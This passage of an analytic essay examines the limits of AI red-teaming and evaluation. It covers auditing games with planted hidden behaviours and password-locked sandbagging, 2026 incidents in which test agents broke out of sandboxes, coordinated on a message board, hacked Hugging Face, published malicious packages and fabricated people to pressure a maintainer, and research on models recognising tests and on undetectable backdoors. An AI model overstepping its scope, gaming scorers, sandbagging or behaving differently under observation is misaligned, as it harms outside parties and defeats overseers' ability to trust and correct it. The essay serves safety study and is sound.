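The drop was much steeper for physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets. Attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% of the time with either of the narrower ones, probably because the model has stronger safeguards against specific and serious dangers. If each attack succeeds independently, a team that makes 20 attempts on this same model has a 5% chance of finding nothing with the broad instructions and a 35% chance with the middle ones, so a small team could easily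 draw the wrong conclusion about the model. The successes with broad instructions may also have been less serious, since the score did not separate mild harms from grave ones.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that a report of few harms reflects the red-teamers' instructions as well as the model, and that developers should publish the instructions with the results. The experiment supports this, although the effects were moderate. In their statistical model, a typical change of target multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm by 1.24. The four text features together explained only about 6% of the variation in results.

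The evidence is better for specificity than for the other features, because the researchers assigned the level of detail themselves. Whether a text had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from. The averages imply that two of the five had examples. Even if those two produced the most successful attacks, there would be a one in ten chance of that happening by luck, and the originals also differed in many other ways. Running thousands of attacks does not solve these problems, because they all came from the same five originals.

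Another limit is that the study used a simulated attacker, although all five originals were written for people. The researchers suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a safety refusal. If this comes from the attacker's own safety training, a human tester would not have the same weakness, and a definition might even help her. People also get bored, compete for prizes and talk to one another. The main patterns also appeared when a leading commercial model served as attacker and then as target, so they are not limited to one small model. An experiment that randomly assigned different instructions to human testers could show whether people respond in the same way.

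### Auditing games with planted faults

An ordinary exercise does not show how many faults the testers missed, even if they had good instructions. Auditing games use planted faults to estimate this. Organisers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then give the model to testers who do not know what the behaviour is.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the teams discovered the objective. Goyal and colleagues write that a team succeeded with access to the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), while the team that could use the model only through an API failed.

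This result gives some support to the case for deeper access, but it depends on a single failure. Even if access made no difference, one failure among four teams would have had a one in four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The result also does not show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of a model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. In most cases they also managed to train the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if any was right.

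The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the model. It did best with tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, which raised its success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. These tools used only the audited model's outputs. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal workings did worse than the best of these. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of them, which was meant to make the model more honest, lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

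Differences between this test and the earlier game may explain why their results seem to conflict. Marks and colleagues used teams of people, and the successful team described above had training data, which none of the tools in AuditBench supplied. The agent in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes used a tool too little, could not separate useful signs from noise, or did not turn evidence into the right guess. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. Intelligence analysts had a similar problem with ACH, which made them better at rating evidence but not at reaching the right answer.

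The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when they trained models on documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less when they used example conversations instead, and its advantage then largely disappeared after the stronger form of training against confession. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether tools that uncover planted behaviours would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

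### A game with innocent models

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so an agent was always right to suspect one. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic included benign models in their game. The game was about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could unless the input contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team had given them odd behaviors to attract suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the two sandbagging models.

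In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but they could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Calling every model a sandbagger would also have got two right, and calling every model benign would have got three right.

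Access to the models' internals helped somewhat. Tools that measured internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also wrongly flagged benign models. Members of the team found the readings hard to interpret and did not know how far to trust them. The red team had made the sandbaggers imitate a weaker model's answers, which defeated the methods that relied on outputs.

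Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training before measuring what a model can do, whether or not they suspect it of sandbagging. This could be more useful than trying to identify sandbaggers, because a developer can measure a model's abilities without knowing why it first hid them. But the training sometimes improved the benign models too, which led to false accusations. Sandbagging that depends on a password may also be easier to overcome than sandbagging that a model develops on its own.

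The game was a hard test because the red team built the models to fool the blue team. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch. The researchers say they cannot estimate a detection rate from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a simpler practice round.

### What access adds for different tasks

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access directly. For three tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model's internal activity it had access to.

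One task was to assess whether a model treated two groups of people differently. More queries and a larger probe helped more than access to the model's internals. This makes sense because the task depends on the model's average outputs, which anyone can estimate by collecting enough of them.

Another task was to detect when a dishonest developer answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive in this task. An auditor who sees only outputs has to trust the company to report them truthfully, much as the contractors who reviewed Iraq's aluminium tubes had to rely on the documents the CIA gave them.

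The last task was to detect when one of four large language models was lying. Access to the layer of internal activity closest to the output helped a lot, but access to deeper layers added little. When the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from their training, a larger probe still helped, but more access did not always help. An auditor worried about unfamiliar kinds of deception might therefore gain more from extra computing power than from access to every layer.

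Companies and auditors could use such results to negotiate. For example, an auditor could accept less access in return for more queries where the two are equally useful. But the fairness and dishonesty tasks used small models trained for the experiment, and the researchers always knew the right answers. The results also apply only to the probes the researchers tried, since a better method might get more from the same access.

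## AI tests in 2026 that went outside their own assumptions

The organisers of an auditing game know what they have hidden, but in July 2026 three organisations learned that they had misjudged their own routine tests of how well AI agents could hack. An agent is a model that uses software tools and works through many steps without a person directing each one. Some of the agents attacked real computers whose owners had no part in the test.

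OpenAI described its case in a technical report in August. The other two accounts are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). All three organisations had switched off some of the usual safeguards, as testers normally do to find out the most a model can do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
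|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | Whether models could find and exploit software flaws | Whether models could break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden data | How seven models did on an old and a new simulated network |
| False assumption | Agents could not reach the Internet or one another | The test environment had no Internet connection | Agents would use the Internet only to fetch tools |
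| Date of the attacks | 11–13 July | From April; a fourth case from January came to light later | 25–28 July |
| Discovery | A security alert on 19 July, then a match with the victim's own findings | A review of old transcripts, begun on 23 July | A security alert on 28 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| First response | Blocked the test and stopped work on the main model | Stopped all cyber tests | Stopped related tests and cut staff access to the most capable models |

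### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, and a research prototype that it had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in an isolated computing environment, or sandbox. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents took credentials and private code.

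OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce correct answers, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company largely to get around a check that OpenAI had apparently never built.

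Hugging Face reported a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this a day later (OpenAI, 2026).

The breach was mainly a failure to act on warnings, because OpenAI's staff had already seen most of the behavior involved. In early May an agent in training received a task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried to get past the block. Later that month agents left one another notes and reached the Internet, and an internal team noticed both. On 27 June an alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, where agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that the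 agents had also gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the Internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. That is fair, though the responders of 5 July did close the route the agents had used and tell the software's maker about the flaw. They did not address the agents' search for routes, and the agents soon found another one. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board. As with the FBI agent's memo about flight students in 2001, the observation had not reached the people who could have acted on it.

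### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The testing company Irregular had built all the environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no Internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

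In one test the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The immediate failure was a configuration error, and in July Anthropic thought this explained most of what had happened. It wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that claim. Its researchers had edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points within the original run. Clearer signs that the Internet was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The research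 model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic now attributes the attacks partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify continuing. It had reported milder forms of both in earlier models. But it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and it admits that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" these incidents. Not anticipating them was a failure of imagination. The possibility did appear early in Mythos 5's run, when its written reasoning included the point that publishing the package on the real Internet would be "NOT okay", but nobody was monitoring the run as it happened.

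The attacks had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic had called its review proactive, but the review began only because another company had confessed first. It did bring the attacks to light, since the victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. In August, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. That set contained the fourth case, which was by then about seven months old. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

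### The 122 runs at AISI

AISI deliberately gave its agents Internet access so that they could download tools, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents used it to act against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it.

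Mythos 5 made nine of the ten runs, out of its total of 43, and GPT-5.6 Sol made one, out of 35. Those are rates of 21% and 3%, but the comparison is shaky because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

AISI had considered the danger of open Internet access and accepted it for earlier, weaker models, but says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The aviation authority had likewise considered suicide hijacking before 2001 and ranked it low based on older hijackings. AISI also had a more recent warning, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach four days before the first of these actions. Four days is not long to redesign a test, and a report of agents escaping a sealed sandbox may not have seemed relevant to a test that already allowed Internet access.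 Still, Anthropic had started checking its records within two days of the disclosure.

### Impossible tasks and a shared contractor

All three organisations also assumed that the agents could complete their tasks in the intended way. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Its creators have said that some may be impossible. These 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This may be partly because agents work longer on hard tasks and so have more time to find the board.

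In some AISI runs, faulty prompts made it seem to agents that no permitted solution existed. But other agents overstepped the limits even when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. A human tester can report an impossible assignment and stop, but in Anthropic's fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then attacked outside systems.

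Each organisation could have made this assumption independently, since it is a natural one to make about a test. A shared contractor can spread errors more directly. Irregular built the environments in all four of Anthropic's cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and concludes that the problem is more in the supply chain for AI tests than in the models. The contractor clearly matters, but the models did not all behave alike under the same misconfiguration, and OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that OpenAI ran itself.

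Laboratories that share a contractor can all make the same mistake, much like red teams that share a blind spot. Suppose each of three laboratories has a 5% chance of leaving a test connected to the Internet by mistake. If they set up their tests independently, the chance that all three make the mistake is one in 8,000. If they all use the same contractor's settings, the chance is 5%, and comparing their settings with each other will not reveal the mistake because the settings match.

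### Searching without a list

These tests measured whether a model could complete a hacking task, and the organisers were mostly not looking for anything else. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a more open-ended test, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory system, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents had e-mail accounts and stored files, and they could run commands. The researchers recorded what went wrong without starting from a list of failures to check. They wrote up eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, damaged the systems they ran on, or reported finishing work that they had not finished.

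A search like this is better suited to finding surprises, and it found several in two weeks. It can't measure how common they are, because the researchers chose cases they found interesting. It also depends on what twenty people think of trying. Conversations with a small group of researchers would probably not have exposed the trouble at OpenAI, which came from thousands of agents working for days on tasks that some of them could not complete. Adapting the method to that setting would require running large numbers of agents in a sealed copy of the test and then reading what they did.

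### Changes to testing

OpenAI had an alert on 27 June but let the run continue, so the main lesson is that an alert is not enough. OpenAI's most relevant change is that it now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Previously, somebody had to make a case for stopping. OpenAI is also adding independent layers of isolation and continuously using its own models to attack its research systems.

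OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate knowing what to look for. Anthropic ran a similar test on its own cases, with mixed results. A new monitor that reviews reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

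Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The companies must confirm that the environment is sealed before each test, monitor it in real time and check that the task has a solution. Before the test, the model should try to break out under close supervision. Prompts should also use instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than descriptions such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured, whereas the description becomes false and gives the model reason to treat real computers as simulated.

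Anthropic acknowledges that its large security effort earlier in the year overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading laboratories to announce such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

AISI used to allow Internet access by default in its cyber tests, but it will now require a reason for granting it. It is also building monitoring that can stop a run. Tighter limits make the tests less realistic, because real attackers use the Internet, and a model without it may look less capable than it is. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling which parts of the network the agents can reach.

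There is some evidence that newer models behave better. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these figures may not predict what they would do to a real company.

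### What the incident reports omit

An incident report can prove that a behaviour is possible, but it is a poor source for how often it happens. The six runs in Anthropic's first search were about one in 23,500, which sounds very rare, while the 80% figure comes from a situation built to provoke the behaviour. Both figures can be right because most ordinary runs never put a model in that situation. A company that changes its tests can make the situation common without noticing.

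First accounts also tend to be incomplete, even when the company is trying to be open. Anthropic's July post reported that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Readers had only this milder version for several weeks, until the later assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic published the correction itself, along with the fourth case and its change of mind about the models' beliefs, which is a reason to trust it more.

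Outside investigators at OpenAI examined the agents more closely than the people. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they could examine as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that the period formally began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events of May or check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so the public account of the missed warnings rests on OpenAI's word. The account is probably reliable about what it admits, since the admissions are embarrassing, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that it is complete. The investigators also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting such reviews affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

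Two of the investigators came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models and study their training data. Its agreement with Anthropic partly provides this. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and covers transcripts from outside the incident period and interviews with staff, who may share confidential information. AISI also intends to use METR. If it does, one small organisation will have reviewed all three cases, and anything METR tends to overlook could be missing from all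 three reviews.

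## Which limits carry over to AI and which do not

The investigators who visited OpenAI could read the messages its agents had exchanged before attacking Hugging Face, whereas historians of the Midway war games depend largely on two officers' memories. AI testing has several such advantages over military and intelligence red-teaming, but it also has new handicaps. The most serious is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. The table gives a judgment for each of the four points where a search can fail.

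| Point of failure | Older example | Does the limit carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of the attack | The Berlin crisis games | Less for known kinds of harm, fully for unknown ones |
| The rules forbid it | Mock attacks on nuclear plants | Yes, and results go out of date faster |
| Organisers overrule the result | Millennium Challenge 2002 | Less, if outsiders can read the transcripts |
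| Nobody acts on the finding | Covert airport tests | Yes, and some faults have no known repair |

### Attacks that nobody thinks of

A developer can copy a model, reset it after every attempt and attack it millions of times, so testers can repeat an attack with only one detail changed. The organisers of Millennium Challenge could restore Blue's ships, but they could not make Blue's staff forget the missile strike. If AI testers find no fault of a familiar kind after many attempts, that is much better evidence that the model has no such fault than a single exercise can give.

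Programs can also search without a human script. In AuditBench, an agent found hidden behaviours most often when a second model wrote varied prompts for it. This partly gets around Schelling's theorem, because the person who starts the program does not have to list the attacks it will try. But somebody still has to decide what counts as harmful. A search for dangerous chemistry could find a thousand new ways to obtain a recipe and still miss an agent that leaves notes for other agents. The incidents of July 2026 happened during tests of hacking skill, whose scores do not show whether the target was real.

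The people who define harm have blind spots. Gillespie and colleagues compare AI red-teaming with the early years of social media, when companies asked their own engineers to judge harmful posts and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Employees who red-team their own company's models may also have conflicting incentives, and non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. This argument rests on analogy, without new data on AI companies, but the same kind of blind spot made cautious Americans poor stand-ins for a reckless Soviet leader.

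A military red team can study its enemy's manuals, weapons and past campaigns. AI testers can do something similar when they imitate criminals who misuse models. Imitation is harder when the danger is the model's own behaviour, because there is no known doctrine to follow. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the nearest parallel is the insider threat, an employee who turns against the organisation. Investigators can learn from many past cases of disloyal employees, and they understand motives such as money and resentment. METR's 44 documented cases of misbehaving agents are a start on a similar record for AI.

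### Scope that goes out of date

Simulation removes some of the exclusions that limit other testers. An agent can try to sabotage a simulated power station as often as the tester likes, which the owner of a real one would never permit. But a sealed simulation leaves out much of the outside world, and the July incidents showed that giving a test access to it can go badly wrong. A model may also recognise an artificial setting as a test more easily.

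Each release is also a new system, so a test result for one version can be a poor predictor of how the next will behave. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, for example, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had.

As an invented example, suppose a thorough test leaves a 2% chance of a serious fault, and each later release has a 5% chance of introducing a new one. After six releases without another test, the chance that the system has a serious fault is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95^6, or about 28%, which is close to the 30% assumed before testing in the earlier calculation. Military networks change too, but a test can lose its value much sooner when a developer releases a new model every few weeks.

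### Rulings and repairs

When Van Riper disputed the ship losses in Millennium Challenge, his expert could recalculate the damage but not rerun the attack. Someone who has the transcripts of an AI test can rescore every response with a different judge. This makes a biased ruling easier to expose if the developer shares the transcripts. Developers often don't, and a company that judges its own product has much the same incentive as the command that judged its own concepts.

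The failure to act on findings carries over to AI almost unchanged. OpenAI's staff had an alert about the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the run continue. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless somebody tracks each finding, fixes the problem and checks that the fix has not caused new ones. Airport auditors asked for much the same process.

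When an AI developer corrects a model that it runs on its own computers, every user gets the correction at once, whereas the TSA has to retrain screeners at hundreds of airports. But many faults have no known correction. Sinha and colleagues cite images with tiny alterations that make a classifier misidentify them, a problem researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. Corrections also don't always spread between companies. After researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had the same one.

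### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Researchers measure this recognition by asking the model, reading its written reasoning or examining its internal activity, and these methods often give conflicting results.

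In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families.

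These scores measure what a model can do when asked. The question may itself arouse suspicion, and the method assumes that the model answers honestly. The models also responded to the style of the model that wrote each transcript. In a separate experiment, all six models rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like ordinary use. A badly mixed set of transcripts could therefore change which model appears most aware.

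Reading a model's reasoning avoids asking it a leading question, but misses any recognition of a test that the model does not write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites an example from AISI's tests of two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only the unprompted mentions would have suggested that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths.

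A model's internal activity might show that it has recognised a test even when its responses don't mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on the internal activity of six models whose weights anyone can download. In every model, the best probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which responses did. The models may have recognised many tests without mentioning it, or the probes may have picked up something else that test questions have in common, such as their format.

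To get a label for checking such tools, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model to print a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to a standard multiple-choice exam. When the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1%.

The researchers then ran three kinds of tool on the model's internal activity from before the sign appeared. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the best version of each tool had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and on one set all three scored close to chance. The model printed the sign mainly for exam-like questions and for only 5% of the prompts in one well-known set of harmful requests, so the study is weaker evidence about how well the tools would work on safety tests.

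### Figures from training runs and system cards

Awareness can rise during training. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show which company's model was more aware.

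Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found a clue to the cause by comparing versions of OLMo 3 that its developer had published from successive stages of training. The model's stated awareness of being evaluated was similar after the first two stages they examined, but substantially higher after a final stage that rewarded it for answers a program could check. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to anticipate what the grader would reward, though the comparison does not test this.

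The system cards that developers publish with new models show that evaluation awareness continued in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports it in about 29% of audit scenarios, based on the model's internal activity. Anthropic described "concerning hints" of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models.

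The difficulty is clearest with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The difference may reflect a great improvement.

But mentions of being evaluated also appeared much more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

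Heidari and colleagues cite an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. This was unusually candid. If an evaluator publishes a low rate of misbehaviour with a caveat, readers may remember only the rate, as people probably forgot the exclusions in weapon tests.

### Experiments that alter the internal signal

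If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, weakening that recognition should make it behave worse. Researchers try to weaken it by steering, which means adding or removing a pattern in the model's internal activity while the model runs.

Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 in this way. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from its operator, with limited effects on other behaviour. The model may therefore be easier to misuse in practice than the ordinary tests suggested. Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation, that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real requests. Testers could try to tell which explanation is right by suppressing the signal on harmful requests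 from real users and seeing whether refusals also fall.

The results for Mythos Preview were similar. Steering made it more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even when steered, it misbehaved less often than two older Claude models did without steering. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in two models did not increase their measured self-preservation bias. The researchers could not steer Claude 4.5 Haiku, for which the experiment would have been most useful because it combined the highest awareness in their sample (42.6%) with a low measured bias.

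Steering can also change more than a model's awareness of being tested. Feng and colleagues identified neurons whose activity differed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their usual level. Holding 5,000 neurons this way reduced stated awareness to 1.4% or less, from between 12.6% and 51.8% depending on the model and the test. One model, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, which seems to confirm that awareness had made it more careful.

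Holding 30,000 neurons lowered QwQ-32B's refusals from 56.5% to 46.4% even on questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the change. Doing the same to random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. In a wider comparison, the missing statements about tests explained at most 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing, so holding them would have lowered refusals even if awareness had no effect on refusing. Unstated awareness could account for at most 39% to 47% of the fall. Attributing the whole fall to awareness would have overstated its effect at least twofold.

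The signal may also come from an attempt to please rather than a plan to deceive. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering one model with features related to flattery raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. A model that tries to please whoever it is talking to may look for signs of what they want, including signs of a test.

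Models can also learn to detect steering. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to do this, and the best detected 95.5% of cases with no false alarms. The trained models were easier to steer than before. They needed special training to detect steering, so this is more a warning about future experiments than an objection to the ones above.

These experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being tested has a modest effect on its willingness to help with misuse and, so far, little measured effect on deception or self-preservation. They are weak evidence that effects on deception and self-preservation are absent, because stopping a model from saying it is being tested does not always stop it from recognizing the test.

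### Airports that knew a test was coming

By Dzakovic's account, some airports did well only when they were warned of a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would give testers the same false reassurance.

Airport managers and AI models get warning of a test from different sources. A manager hears about it from another person, which an agency can prevent by keeping the date secret. A model can recognise a test from its contents, such as a tidy exam question or an implausible story about a company. The nearest airport example is the local testers who always used the same bag. Donnelly and colleagues cite a finding that models trained on information about how evaluations are designed may behave more safely in them, even when they never mention a test.

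Disguising tests better may help. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the style of the original model still affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. Replacing replies therefore does not remove every trace of the conversation's origin, though this does not show that a model would recognise the conversation as a test.

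Screeners who are warned about a test presumably try harder, so the results will predictably overstate their usual performance. A model that recognises a test may also behave better, but it may instead hide its abilities, or behave worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. Mythos 5, for example, treated real computers as part of a simulation and attacked them. Testers therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of a test by assuming that it always behaves somewhat worse in real use.

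An airport auditor can also leave out the visits that somebody announced, but an AI tester can leave out the runs in which a model recognised the test only if the tester knows which ones they were. Suppose a model recognises 600 of 1,000 tests and its output mentions this in 200 of them. If it never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not, it misbehaves in 40 runs, a measured rate of 4%. Leaving out the 200 runs in which it mentioned the test raises the rate only to 5%, half the true rate in ordinary use.

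AI testers have an advantage here because they can give the same model the same task thousands of times, with and without a sentence stating that it is a test. The FAA never made such a comparison at airports. Donnelly and colleagues made one with their specially trained model, and on one set of harmful requests the sentence raised the rate of section signs from 5.0% to 94.3%.

### Can behavioural testing suffice?

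Behavioural testing assesses a system by its outputs and actions. Some researchers think strong assurance also requires mechanistic understanding, meaning knowledge of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour.

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that some planted faults are practically impossible to find by examining a system's outputs. They considered a client who hires a dishonest contractor to train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans. The contractor builds in a check for a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier handles ordinary applications normally, but the contractor can flip the decision on any application by making small changes so that it contains a valid signature.

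A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. Suppose one input in 2^128 contains a valid signature. A program that tried a billion random inputs a second for a hundred years would have about one chance in 10^20 of finding one. Running the test millions of times, a big advantage elsewhere, makes almost no difference here.

The proof concerns faults that somebody hides deliberately. It does not show that ordinary training produces such faults, and in AuditBench an agent found many planted behaviours from outputs alone. The proof matters most to a buyer who has no control over how a model was trained. Goldwasser and her colleagues also constructed faults, in some simple kinds of network, that stay hidden even from someone who can examine the whole network, so mechanistic understanding would not be a complete remedy either.

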